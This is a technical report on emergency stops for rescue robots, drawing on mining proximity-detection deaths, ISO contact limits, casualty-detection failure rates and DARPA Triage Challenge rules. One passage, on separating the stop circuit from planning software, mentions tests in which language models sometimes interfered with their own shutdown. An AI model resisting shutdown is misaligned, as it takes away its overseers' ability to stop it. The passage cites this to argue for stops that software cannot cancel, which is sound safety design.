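Coal mines provide the best evidence that a handheld stop control is not enough. A continuous mining machine cuts coal with a rotating drum while its operator walks nearby with a remote control. The operator sees the machine directly, without the video delay a rescue operator faces. Even so, these machines have repeatedly crushed people, often their operators, against tunnel walls in the United States.

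In 2015 the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) required most of these machines to have proximity detection, which stops the machine when a miner gets too close. MSHA's *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015) counts 34 deaths between 1984 and 2013 that such a system could have prevented. All 34 happened while the operator was moving or repositioning the machine, so the rule requires the machine to stop before it touches a miner during those movements. The requirement does not apply while the machine is cutting coal, because keeping the operator away then could put them in the path of other vehicles. MSHA (2015) expected the rule to prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries over ten years.

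The approved systems create magnetic fields around the machine, and each miner wears a tag that measures the fields. They are stronger closer to the machine, so the reading shows roughly how far away the miner is. The system gives a warning at one distance and stops the machine at a shorter one.

*Performance Summary of Continuous Mining Machine Proximity Detection Systems*, by Bissert, DuCarme and colleagues, describes tests of these systems at nine mines. Researchers at NIOSH, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, carried a tag towards a stationary machine. Repeated measurements at the same spot mostly agreed to within 5 inches (13 centimetres), but the stopping point varied between mines by an average of 4.7 feet (1.4 metres), and by up to 11.7 feet (3.6 metres). Bissert and colleagues think this was mostly because installers and operators had chosen different settings.

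Operators have since died beside machines that had proximity detection:

- In West Virginia in 2017, an operator was overriding the system with a switch on the remote control when the machine crushed him. According to MSHA's *Fatality #8*, the machine's records showed about 1,000 uses of the override in the previous week. Other operators told investigators that it saved time.
- In Indiana in 2022, metal around an operator's tag made the system place him outside the danger zone. MSHA's *Fatal Machinery Accident* adds that the system had also failed to notice a fault in one of its own field generators, although that fault did not cause the death.
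- In Illinois in March 2026, an operator died with the remote control on him and his tag inside a metal part of the machine. MSHA's *Machinery Accident Fatality Report* describes how two colleagues had to throw their own tags clear before anyone could move the machine off him.

These cases show that people defeat a protective stop that slows their work, though they can't show how many lives proximity detection has saved. The Illinois accident also shows that a stop can hold a machine against the person it has trapped. A rescue robot's escape mode, in which it moves slowly while the operator holds down a control, should therefore override its protective stop too.

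NIOSH's *Proximity Detection Zones* describes a less obstructive system that blocks only dangerous motions. A rescue robot could work the same way, unable to drive towards a person but still able to back away.

Tags could protect medics, but a casualty is unlikely to be wearing one. Tags are not fully dependable for medics either. Rescuers may well carry both a handheld radio and a gas detector, and Caruana reports in *Proximity detection devices affected by interference underground* that either device can disable the protection when it is within several inches of a tag.

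### Speed limits and protective stops

Some factory robots share a space with people by measuring the gap to the nearest person and slowing or stopping before it becomes too small. This is called speed and separation monitoring. The rules for it were originally in a specification called ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions, ISO has now incorporated them into ISO 10218-2, its 2025 standard for industrial robot installations. The formula in the earlier specification, with its two allowances for measurement error combined, is:

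*S* = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*

*S* is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. *S*<sub>h</sub> is how far the person moves before the robot stops, *S*<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and *S*<sub>s</sub> is its braking distance. *C* allows for a reaching hand or arm, as in the light-curtain formula, and *Z* covers errors in the measured positions.

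Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking. With 0.1 metres allowed for measurement error and *C* set to zero, it needs a gap of 1.3 metres to a motionless casualty, compared with 3.4 metres for the remote operator in the earlier example. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they cover about 2.1 metres before it stops, so the automatic stop also needs a gap of about 3.4 metres.

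The stopping-distance formula also gives a speed limit if the robot's own reaction time replaces the operator's delays. With 2 metres of clear space after the allowances, this robot could travel at up to 2 metres per second. The limit would fall to 0.86 metres per second with half a metre of clear space and 0.26 with 10 centimetres. Space that the sensors can't measure, such as the far side of a slab, should not count as clear.

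Athena has the sensors to measure these gaps. Each end of the robot has a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and a depth camera that covers the area just in front. Fabian and colleagues give the lidar's accuracy as 2 centimetres or better at 10 metres. Measuring the distance to an object is therefore fairly easy, but telling whether the object is a person is harder.

### Telling a person from rubble

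A factory robot can treat anything that enters its workspace as a possible person, but a rescue robot that halted at every nearby obstacle could not cross debris. A robot that can climb over rubble can also climb over a casualty. Athena, for example, can climb a 41-centimetre step, which is higher than most people lying flat.

Casualties are hard to recognise because most detection software learns from pictures of upright people. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) tested ten detectors on people standing, walking, sitting or lying, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. Some detectors used only lidar, while others added a colour camera, a thermal camera or both.

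Kramer and colleagues scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the box the software draws around the person overlaps the correct box by at least 50%. The detectors scored between 41 and 71 for people walking, but only between 2 and 24 for people lying down. The detector with the best overall score, which used all three sensors, scored 18 for people lying down. When the training data contained nobody lying down, every detector's score for that pose fell almost to zero.

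A detector can find most of the people and still score low, because slightly misplaced boxes also lower the score. That error matters less for a protective stop. The test included people partly buried in debris but left out anyone closer than 5 metres or almost invisible to the lidar. It therefore provides little evidence of how detectors perform in the last few metres, where a protective stop has to work.

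Other recent experiments give a clearer idea of how often detectors fail:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drone photographs of wilderness, clear images | Missed 21–25% of people |
| Drone photographs of staged rescues, clear images | Missed 11–12% of people |
| Inspection robot, road and tank scenes | Missed 20% of target objects |
| Inspection robot, building scene | Missed 50% of target objects |

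The drone results are from *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of software for finding people from the air. *SAFARI* (2026) describes the inspection robot and attributes the poor result in the building to low contrast between the objects and their background. That robot also mistook rubble from a collapsed building for a human. If such a detector controlled a protective stop, the robot would sometimes halt for rubble and sometimes fail to halt for a person.

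Fog, smoke and dust make detection harder still. In a fog test in *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026), detection from a colour camera failed completely at 7 to 12 metres. With depth data, the software detected its targets at that range with confidence scores of 0.80 to 0.91 out of 1. These scores are the software's own estimates, though, and don't show how often it misses someone. Thick dust could also affect the depth data, since many depth sensors rely on light that dust scatters. A thermal camera usually works better in smoke, but it can't detect the warmth of a body under a layer of debris.

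*HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a camera that recognises clothing by the wavelengths of light it reflects. Because the camera doesn't rely on body shape, it could help detect a half-buried casualty. But it can also react to clothes that nobody is wearing, which are common in a collapsed home, and a coat of dust would probably hide the fabric's colours.

A detector that misses a motionless casualty in one image is likely to miss them in the next, because they look much the same in both. Checking several images in a row therefore helps less than it would if misses were random. With random misses, a detector that missed a person in a quarter of images would miss them in five consecutive images only about once in 1,000 times. Viewing the casualty from a different angle should help more than taking extra images from the same angle.

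Detection software should therefore be able to stop a robot, but its failure to find anyone should not be enough to let the robot climb onto debris. A workable rule is for the robot to slow to a crawl near anything it can't identify, and to stop if the object might be a person. An operator or rescuer should check the ground before the robot puts its weight on it. If the robot can't contact anyone, it should go round the debris or wait. This would leave some places unsearched, but a robot that climbed onto unchecked debris could crush someone underneath.

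### Limits on force and pressure

A casualty whom the sensors miss still has some protection if the robot can't hit or press hard. ISO/TS 15066 set limits for contact between a robot and each part of the body, based largely on when healthy adults begin to feel pain. These are some of its limits for steady contact, such as when a robot clamps a body part against something:

| Part of the body | Greatest force | Greatest pressure |
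|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 210 N/cm² |
| Chest, at the breastbone | 140 N | 120 N/cm² |

The robot has to meet limits on both force and pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact. A push of 100 newtons on the chest is within the force limit, but through a metal edge half a square centimetre in area it produces 200 N/cm², well over the pressure limit. Rounded, padded surfaces are therefore safer. For a brief knock to a part of the body that is free to move away, the limits are twice as high, except on the head.

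These limits rule out letting a robot of Athena's size climb over anyone. Athena weighs 50 kilograms and presses on the ground with about 490 newtons, which would be three and a half times the limit if it all rested on someone's chest. Limiting motor power would not help, because the force comes from the robot's weight.

An arm or gripper is easier to limit. Athena's 170-newton grip exceeds the 140 newtons that the specification allows on a hand, so the software should set a lower maximum near people. The force sensor in Athena's wrist can detect when the gripper presses on someone, but not when the robot's elbow does. Also checking the effort of each joint motor would detect contact along more of the arm.

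The force limit also determines how fast a robot may be moving when it hits someone. If the body behaves like a spring, the highest speed is:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

*F* is the force limit and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. *μ* is the combined effective mass, which is *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / (*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>) for a robot of mass *m*<sub>1</sub> and a body part of mass *m*<sub>2</sub>. For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms.

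For a 50-kilogram robot and a person who is free to move back, the formula gives a maximum speed of 0.38 metres per second. If the person's back is against a slab, the lower limit for steady contact applies and *μ* is the robot's whole mass. The maximum is then about 0.13 metres per second, or 0.06 for a 200-kilogram robot. These figures assume that the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact, so the true limits would be lower.

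At 0.13 metres per second, a robot would take more than six minutes to travel 50 metres. That is too slow for a whole search, but reasonable for the last metre of its approach to a possible casualty.

Even these speeds may be too high for someone with a crushed chest or an injured spine. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) applies only to industrial robots, though it suggests that its principles can be useful elsewhere. ISO (2025) also lists public access among the conditions outside the normal scope of ISO 10218-2. The contact limits may change, since DIN's *Collaborative Safety* shows that work on a new standard for them began in June 2025. Until there are limits for injured people, rescue teams should treat the existing ones as the maximum for accidental contact and plan to avoid contact altogether.

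### Boundaries the robot may not cross

A boundary can protect a casualty whom the sensors no longer detect. Once anyone finds a casualty, the robot should mark their position on its map and keep out of the area around it, even if dust later hides them. A medic could still let the robot in, for example to deliver water, at a speed and force suitable for contact.

The robot has to begin braking before it reaches the boundary. Its distance from the line at that moment must be at least:

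*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

The first two terms give the stopping distance, where *T* is the robot's own reaction time, and *e* is the possible error in its position. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot in the earlier example needs only 0.23 metres to stop. But if its position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, *e* is 2 metres after a 200-metre drive. Underground, the position error can therefore matter much more than the stopping distance. The robot can reduce this error by measuring its position again from a landmark near the casualty.

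Software can also calculate a boundary around a danger. *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a system for Spot that estimates the heat radiation around a fire and treats any space above a threshold as impassable. The radiation falls with the square of the distance:

*q* = *χP* / (4π*r*²)

Here *q* is the radiation reaching each square metre, *P* is the fire's power, *r* is the distance from its centre, and *χ* is the share of that power emitted as radiation, which the system sets at 0.35. For a one-megawatt fire and a threshold of 5 kilowatts per square metre, the boundary would be 2.4 metres from the centre. A fire can grow quickly, so the robot has to keep updating the boundary and leave itself a way out.

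### Keep the stop circuit separate from the planning software

Speed limits, protective stops and boundaries are much less dependable if they run on the computer that plans the robot's actions. If that computer freezes, the robot may lose these protections and its ability to steer at the same time.

Athena's wired stop avoids this problem. One computer on the robot processes sensor data and handles navigation and movement, but a separate board controls motor power. Electronic switches on that board pass power only while they receive an enabling signal, carried by a wire connected to the buttons on the arm. Pressing a button interrupts the signal, so the motors lose power even if the planning computer and the board's microcontroller have both failed.

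The remote stop is less independent than the buttons because its receiver signals the microcontroller, which then has to turn off the switches. If the microcontroller froze with the switches on, the operator's command could reach the robot without stopping it. Designers could fix this by connecting the receiver to a relay on the same wire as the buttons, so that a remote stop would interrupt the enabling signal directly.

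A protective stop should use that wire too. Athena's main computer processes the lidar data, so a protective stop that relied on lidar would fail if the computer did. A separate distance sensor with its own simple controller could interrupt the enabling signal without the main computer. It could not tell a person from a rock, so the crew would need a slow mode for crossing debris. The sensor's controller should also enforce the speed limit in that mode, using its own measurement of how fast the tracks are turning.

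An independent circuit can perform a category 1 stop. It signals the main computer to halt the robot, then cuts the power after a fixed time whether or not the computer has responded. With a one-second delay, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second could travel another half metre if its computer had failed. A robot that needs power to stand is harder to protect this way, because the independent circuit has to include a controller that can keep the robot balanced.

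Separation is especially important for robots whose planning software uses a learned model, because nobody can predict everything such a model will do. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, recommends safety layers that still work when the AI is wrong, including zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. In tests, language models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, and researchers dispute why. The planning software should be able to trigger a stop, but it should have no way to cancel one, raise the speed or force limits, or move a boundary.

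## Decide who can stop the robot, and help them do it in time

Automatic stops fail when the sensors miss a casualty or the software mistakes one for rubble, so a rescue team still needs someone to notice the danger and press a stop button. That could be a supervisor at a screen, a spotter with a direct view, a nearby medic or the casualty, and the people who can see the danger best are usually the ones the robot could hurt.

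### What the supervisor can't see

A supervisor sees only what the cameras point at. Suppose a robot as wide as Athena (50 centimetres) has a camera in the middle of its front edge with a 60-degree field of view. The picture covers the robot's full width only at 43 centimetres ahead or farther, so a hand lying in front of one track would disappear from the picture just before the track reached it. More cameras fill the gaps but give the supervisor more pictures to watch. Distances are also hard to judge from a flat picture, and without a microphone on the robot, the supervisor won't hear someone cry out.

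In *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues describe how demanding this is in practice. They trained as robot operators in a five-day exercise run by KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency response organisation. The main robot, Telemax, had an arm and four cameras. A separate operator drove a smaller robot behind Telemax to film it, as KHG does on every robot mission.

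In the hardest task, the operator drove Telemax to a mock-up of a contaminated room and opened the door with a wire loop. The operator then had to find an object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container and drive out. Three trainees did the task in about 65 minutes on average, and two needed help. A safety spotter near the robot had to guide the operator to get the robot out safely.

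Chiou and colleagues concluded that the operator's attention was the main limit on performance. Operators had to interpret narrow, sometimes poor pictures while controlling a complicated machine by hand, and they made many unnecessary movements as they tired. These are informal observations of a few trainees, and KHG's regular operators would presumably do better. However, the spotter could stand near the robot only because there was no real radiation, so operators in a real accident would have to manage without that help.

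### Driving by hand, with software or both

Letting software drive should leave the operator more attention for people in the robot's path. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) tested three ways of controlling a simulated robot in an 11 by 13.5 metre maze. Participants steered with a joystick, chose destinations for the robot to reach by itself, or switched between the two whenever they liked.

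In one part of the maze, the researchers impaired the robot by adding errors to its laser measurements. In another, they distracted participants by having them judge whether pairs of pictures showed the same three-dimensional shape, and told them to put this ahead of driving. Each participant tried all three methods, and 23 of the 24 produced usable data.

| Control method | Average collisions | Average time | Workload score |
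|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 2.43 | 430 s | 47.8 |
| Software drives to chosen points | 0.61 | 484 s | 35.2 |
| Operator switches between them | 0.57 | 414 s | 41.4 |

A higher workload score means participants found the task harder. Switching was the fastest method and had about as few collisions as letting the software drive. When people used the joystick, most collisions happened while they were trying to drive and do the shape task at the same time.

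This is good evidence for letting an operator hand over the driving before answering a radio call or briefing a commander, but weaker evidence that casualties would be safe in the meantime. The robot had a complete map of the maze, and the obstacles were walls, which a laser scanner detects much more easily than a person lying in debris. Near a casualty, a distracted operator should halt the robot instead.

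Letting the software drive also doesn't free all of the operator's attention. The shape task took 33.2 seconds when participants had no robot to look after and 39.5 seconds when the software was driving. Chiou and colleagues noticed that most participants were more relaxed when the software drove. This could slow their reaction to an emergency, but the experiment didn't test that.

### When supervisors step in

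A supervisor also has to decide whether a problem is serious enough to interrupt the robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied this decision at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels based on maps from CSIRO's work in DARPA's underground contest.

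In each tunnel, the robot ran into a problem the researchers had planned, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. The participant could step in once, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Marking the point ended the session, and the researchers later continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced participants. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time to free itself, and their help was more useful. The area the robot covered after a novice stepped in was not significantly different from the area it covered without help. Novices were still about as confident as the experienced group, with average self-ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10.

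The experienced group was very small. The statistics are also probably less certain than they look, because the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent even though each person made four.

The experiment measured how people helped a robot in difficulty, which may call for different judgment from an emergency stop. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark for a timely intervention was 10 seconds after the robot got stuck. A robot approaching a casualty at 0.5 metres per second would travel 5 metres in that time. The patience that made experienced participants more effective could therefore be dangerous near people. Training should teach operators to wait when a robot is merely stuck, but to stop it immediately if someone might be in its path.

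Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Asking would be useful when the robot can't identify an object ahead, provided it halts first. It won't help if the software has classified a casualty as rubble with high confidence, because the robot then won't ask.

### Watching several robots

Attention becomes much scarcer when one person supervises several robots. Suppose a supervisor looks at each robot's picture for *s* seconds in turn. With *n* robots, a danger that arises at a random moment goes unseen for an average of:

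*w* = (*n* − 1)²*s* / (2*n*)

The supervisor is looking at a different robot with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the wait then averages half of the (*n* − 1)*s* seconds spent on the others. The table assumes that the supervisor spends 3 seconds on each picture and that the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second.

| Robots | Average wait | Longest wait | Distance travelled in the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
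| 1 | 0 s | 0 s | 0 m |
| 2 | 0.75 s | 3 s | 1.5 m |
| 5 | 4.8 s | 12 s | 6 m |
| 10 | 12 s | 27 s | 13.5 m |

These waits add to the video delay and the operator's reaction time. With ten robots, one could travel several times DARPA's 2-metre standoff distance before anyone looked at it.

A real supervisor would spend more time on robots that seemed to be in trouble, and so take longer to get to the others. A robot driving smoothly towards a casualty it hasn't recognised doesn't seem to be in trouble, so the supervisor could easily neglect it.

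A simple protection is to let only one robot per supervisor move near casualties at a time. The others can search areas that rescuers have cleared, or wait. The software should also enlarge the picture from the robot nearest to a person, so the supervisor doesn't have to find it among ten small ones.

The stop control needs to be just as easy to find. In the CSIRO simulator, the supervisor had to select a robot before shutting it down from an emergency panel. In a real emergency, selecting a robot would delay the stop, and selecting the wrong one would leave the dangerous robot moving. A single physical button that halts all of a team's ground robots is safer, as long as robots that need power to stand stay upright. The supervisor can then restart the robots that weren't involved.

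### Two people for one robot

Researchers recognised the value of a second person more than twenty years ago. *Moonlight in Miami* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) studied rescuers who drove robots remotely during a 16-hour disaster drill. Operators spent more time working out the condition of the robot and its surroundings than driving. They struggled to fit the robot's view into their understanding of the site, and compensated by talking to teammates there. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Burke and Murphy, 2004) argued for two people working together on a robot search.

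Emergency stops probably work best when one person drives the robot while another watches for people and holds the stop button. The second person doesn't have to think about steering or lose time moving a hand from the joystick to the button.

The second person watching for danger should have a different view from the first if possible, for example from a drone or from a following robot like KHG's. If each person independently missed one danger in five, both would miss only one in 25. But if they watch the same picture, their misses aren't all independent, because neither can see a hand outside the camera's view.

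A rescue service that is short of staff would struggle to assign two people to every robot, since a team with ten robots would need twenty. It makes more sense to assign a second person only to a robot working near casualties, and let one supervisor watch several robots elsewhere.

### Give the spotter a transmitter

A spotter who can see the robot directly avoids the video delay and can see what is beside and behind the robot. In the earlier example, the robot travelled 3.4 metres before a remote operator could stop it. If a spotter had the same one-second reaction time and a nearby transmitter with almost no delay, the distance would fall to about 2.3 metres.

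That advantage disappears if the spotter has to tell someone else to press the button. Suppose the spotter needs a second to notice the danger and another to say "stop", and the operator needs half a second to react. With the same quarter-second link delay as before, the robot would travel about 4.9 metres, further than if the operator had seen the danger on the screen. So every spotter should carry a stop transmitter.

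Spotters also have to know which robot they are watching. DARPA's Triage Challenge rules required teams to mark identical robots so people could tell them apart from a distance, and to fit distinguishing lights for night runs. Telling the robots apart matters even when a spotter can stop them all at once, because someone then has to find out which one caused the problem.

A medic may have the best view of all, but under the June 2026 rules, medics could not trigger a team's wireless stop. DARPA required the medics' app to show where the casualties were and how badly they were hurt, but did not require it to have a stop control. A medic who saw a robot heading for a patient might have had to call for help or go to the button on the robot.

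Adding a stop control to the app would be better than nothing, but a phone may be locked or in a pocket, and its screen may not respond to a wet glove. A separate button clipped to the medic's vest would be faster. The robot shouldn't require a constant heartbeat signal from this button, or it would halt whenever a medic walked out of range. Without one, the button can't stop a robot that is out of range, so it can't replace the operator's stop link, and it should have a light that shows whether it can reach a robot.

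Spotters are of little use where people can't safely go. In a narrow void deep inside a collapsed building, a second camera may provide the only other view. On open rubble or in a street, relying on the supervisor alone is much harder to justify.

### How DARPA enforced the distance from casualties

DARPA made each team responsible for stopping a robot that seemed out of control or got too close to a casualty, and kept the organiser's stop as a backup. Under the June rules, the consequences depended on what had gone wrong:

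| What happened | Consequence in the June 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| A robot came within the standoff distance | Emergency stop; the run could continue if an official judged it safe |
| A robot crossed the course boundary | The run ended for that robot |
| A team could no longer operate a robot safely | That robot stayed stopped for the rest of the run |
| A robot hit a casualty | The whole run ended immediately |

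DARPA replaced these rules with a final version on 24 August, so some details may have changed before the November event.

The penalties encouraged teams to stop early. A team that halted a robot when it came too close might lose a minute or two, while one that waited could lose the whole run. A rescue service should create a similar incentive by never counting a precautionary stop against the operator.

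Another part of the scoring, however, gave an unsure operator a small reason to wait. DARPA planned a bonus for each minute of autonomous operation in the runs with medics, which was meant to reward robots that could work unaided. Picking up a controller or stepping up to the base station counted as at least 15 seconds of manual control, even if the operator needed only a moment.

In runs with medics, the robots' launch area could be up to 350 feet (107 metres) from the course entrance, so teams depended heavily on DARPA's spotters. Each team also had two safety officers who could trigger its wireless stop, but their main job was to protect people in the team's own area. DARPA's spotters normally stood outside the course or in zones without casualties, so even they might not see someone inside a building or behind a car.

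### The November 2026 final

The final took place from 5 to 13 November at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. After tests of individual skills, the four best teams entered two 25-minute semi-final scenarios, one by day and one at night. The top two then competed in a last scenario, according to TecnoAndroid.

The leader of RoboScout, the winning team, said that nothing worked on the first day, and the team retrained its AI models overnight. It came second in the semi-finals before beating DART, which had won the previous two events using only drones. DARPA's *Triage Challenge* page lists prizes of $1.5 million for RoboScout and $500,000 for DART.

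Infobae reports that RoboScout's robots and medics together found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. The three robot dogs could look inside buildings and under vehicles, where the drones could not see. DART's drones were very fast but could assess each casualty only once.

The result will probably encourage other teams to use ground robots, which the rules allowed closer to casualties than RoboScout's drones. That makes a dependable stop more important. Infobae also reports that RoboScout's share of manual control was almost 40%, just under the limit for an autonomy bonus. Its operators therefore had a reason to avoid manual control for the rest of the run.

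The reports by Infobae, TecnoAndroid and Herschbach mention no emergency stops or collisions. If the collision rule stayed the same in August, RoboScout is unlikely to have hit anyone in its winning run, because a collision would have ended the run. But a robot could have come too close to someone, stopped and carried on without these reports mentioning it. Rescue services would learn more if DARPA published the number of stops, who triggered them and how close each robot was to a person at the time.

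### Buttons on the robot

A person beside the robot can see why it has to stop, but reaching the button on it can put them in danger. Athena's arm can extend 1.54 metres from the robot's centre, about twice as far as most people can reach, so a rescuer would have to come well within the arm's range to press a button on the robot's body.

Reaching a moving robot can also take too long. A rescuer walking at 1.6 metres per second would need 50 seconds to catch a robot that started 5 metres ahead and was driving away at 1.5 metres per second. On rubble, the rescuer might never catch it. A rescuer can reach an approaching robot sooner, but has to stand in its path. The button is therefore most useful when the robot is slow, stuck or already touching someone.

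A casualty is in an even worse position. If the robot is meant to keep 2 metres away, the casualty can't reach its button until it has already come too close. The casualty may also be unconscious, have both arms trapped or not know that the robot has a button.

Designers can make the stop easier to reach by fitting several buttons, including some low on the sides for a person lying down. A pull cord around the robot would be easier to reach from any direction. Both would cause false stops as the robot squeezed through debris, and a loose cord could snag. For narrow spaces, buttons recessed behind a raised rim are probably the best compromise.

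A casualty who can't reach a button may still be able to shout. RoboScout's dogs carried microphones and loudspeakers, and similar equipment could let a robot halt when it detects the word "stop" or a scream. This should only supplement other ways to trigger a protective stop, since noise could hide the shout and the casualty might speak another language. If the robot halted safely, a false alarm would only delay it briefly.

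### Threehalves: keep the robot in sight

Threehalves is an unfinished teleoperated robot that combines several of these ideas. Its operator is supposed to keep it in sight, its stop button is on its stomach, and its joints are designed to lock if something pierces its air tanks.

Keeping the robot in sight restores much of what makes an emergency stop work in a factory, but it rules out much of the work rescuers most need robots for, such as searching a void deep inside a collapsed building. A robot that must stay in sight is better suited to open rubble, or to a room where the operator can stand safely.

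Someone facing the robot could easily find and press a stop button on its stomach. But if the robot has arms at its sides, the button would be between them, so a rescuer would have to step into the most dangerous space to press it. The robot's body could also cover the button if it fell forwards. A second button on its back would let a rescuer approach from behind, and would still be reachable after a forward fall.

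Locking the joints makes sense when a punctured tank would otherwise make the robot collapse onto someone. But if an arm or hand is pressing on a person when the joints lock, the robot could trap them, as brakes can on an electric arm. Rescuers would need a manual release that works without air pressure. They should support the robot's weight before using it, because releasing the joints could drop the robot onto the casualty.

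Threehalves is unfinished, so these planned features still need testing. The operator's direct view is likely to be the most valuable, because an operator who can see the whole scene may prevent harm, while a stop button and locking joints limit it once something has gone wrong.

### Let many people stop the robot and few restart it

Restarting a robot should require more authority than stopping it. A person who sees immediate danger shouldn't have to find a commander before stopping it. Restarting is less urgent, and whoever does it needs to know why the robot stopped and whether everyone is clear of it.

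Under DARPA's rules, a team's supervisor, operators and safety officers could all trigger its wireless stop, but if a safety officer did so, the supervisor had to authorise and carry out the reset. Team members couldn't swap roles once a run had started, so everyone knew who was responsible. After DARPA used its own stop, robots that weren't involved could restart if the team had corrected the danger.

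Two people may stop the same robot for different reasons. For example, a medic may stop it because a patient's arm is in the way, and an engineer because the floor is moving. If the medic's all-clear released both stops, the robot could drive onto a floor that was about to collapse. The robot should record each stop separately and stay still until each one has been cleared.

Factories use a similar system for maintenance, in which each worker puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch. But in a disaster, the person who pressed the button may have left with a casualty, so the team needs to name one person who can clear someone else's stop after checking the area, preferably by speaking to a rescuer beside the robot. At KHG, that could be the head of the operation, who is responsible for the crew's safety and can already intervene in robot tasks.

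### If anyone can halt a rescue

Giving more people a stop button makes mistaken stops more likely, and these can also lead to deaths. In DARPA's scenarios, casualties in the most urgent group had life-threatening bleeding and needed treatment within five minutes. If a robot was about to find one of them, a two-minute stop would use up 40% of that time. Halting every ground robot because of a problem with one could delay help for several people.

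A team can limit the disruption by making each stop only as broad as it needs to be. The button on a robot should halt just that robot. A medic's transmitter should halt the robots close by, and only the supervisor and the person in charge of the whole scene should be able to halt all of them. If a robot can't reliably measure how close the medic is, it should stop anyway.

Stopping the robot should never require a password or a second press to confirm. Those steps would prevent some accidental stops, but they would also delay necessary ones. A quick but careful reset is a better way to reduce the time lost to accidental stops. The robot can show the supervisor which button someone pressed and send pictures from all its cameras, so the supervisor can start checking the area immediately.

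Frightened casualties might stop a robot that poses no physical danger. Someone trapped in the dark has good reason to fear a machine coming towards them, and may not know that it is there to help. The supervisor should treat this as a legitimate stop and, before moving the robot again, either ask a medic to talk to the person or talk to them through the robot's loudspeaker.

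## Test the stop and check it against the rules

An emergency stop that works in the workshop can still fail when the robot is behind a wall or on a staircase, or when its computer freezes. Before taking the robot to a disaster, a rescue team should recreate each of these situations and test the stop with nobody near the robot.

### Existing models for a stop test

To qualify for the final of the underground contest, teams had to send in videos of all three emergency stops working on each type of robot. DARPA's *Qualification Guide* (2021) requires videos of the wireless stops to show the robot and the stop control at the same time, so a viewer can see the robot halt when someone presses the control.

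The guide does not specify a number of trials. It let teams film one representative version of a robot that could carry different payloads, although a heavier payload can lengthen the braking distance or tip the robot over. Teams had to report significant changes, such as new radio hardware, and DARPA could then ask for another demonstration. Rescue services likewise have good reason to repeat the tests whenever they change a robot's radio, software, tracks or payload.

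RoboCup Rescue is a contest in which research robots cross standard obstacle courses. The rules in the RoboCupRescue Robot League's *2023 Championship, Bordeaux, France* (2023) do not include an inspection of the robot's own emergency stop. The score sheet lists "Push E-Stops", but as a task for the robot's arm.

The contest still has much of what a stop test needs. The courses include 15-degree slopes, sand, gravel and stairs of up to 45 degrees. The operator can't see the robot, a box weakens the radio signal, and a member of another team keeps score. A rescue service should also have someone from another team score its stop tests, because the people who built a stop may be too ready to excuse a failure.

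### Six tests, from the easiest to the hardest

The team should first write down the longest distance the robot may travel after someone presses the stop. In the earlier example, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second could travel at most 1.25 metres after the press. The team can then film the robot and the stop control together against a marked floor. Video at 60 frames per second shows when the robot halts to within about 17 milliseconds.

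| Test | What to do | The stop fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each control alone | Drive on level ground and use one stop control while all the others permit movement | The robot travels too far, or needs a second press |
| 2. Edge of radio range | Weaken the signal in steps and press the stop at each step | The robot neither obeys the command nor stops at its timeout |
| 3. Link cut in mid-movement | Switch off the transmitter while the robot drives, turns or swings its arm | The robot follows its last command past the timeout, or moves when the link returns |
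| 4. Planning software frozen | Pause the program while the robot is moving, then use each control | Any control no longer works |
| 5. Slope | Stop on the steepest slope and stairs allowed, facing up, down and across | The robot slides, tips over or drops its load |
| 6. Several robots | Stop one robot, then all of them, while every camera sends video | The wrong robot stops, or any robot keeps moving |

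If the team uses two controls together in the first test, it could miss one that doesn't work. DARPA has a rule against the opposite problem, in which a "run" signal from its receiver prevents a robot from obeying another stop. The team should also check the latch by sending a drive command to the stopped robot and then restarting its computer and radio. DARPA's receiver would fail the restart check because restarting it clears the stop.

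An attenuator, a device that weakens a radio signal by a known amount, makes the second test repeatable. The team should then repeat the test in a real building, moving the robot a few centimetres between trials because reflections create small spots where the signal is weak. It should also test each radio with the others switched off. For Athena, this would include testing the slow LoRa radio behind a wall, which its published trials did not do.

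In the third test, the timing of the link cut matters. The robotic rubbish bins in New York kept driving because the link failed after a drive command and before the stop command. A tester who switched off the transmitter only when the robot was idle would miss that fault. The tester should hold the joystick forward and cut the link at many moments. In some trials, the tester should also press the stop while the link is down and check that the robot stays still when the link returns.

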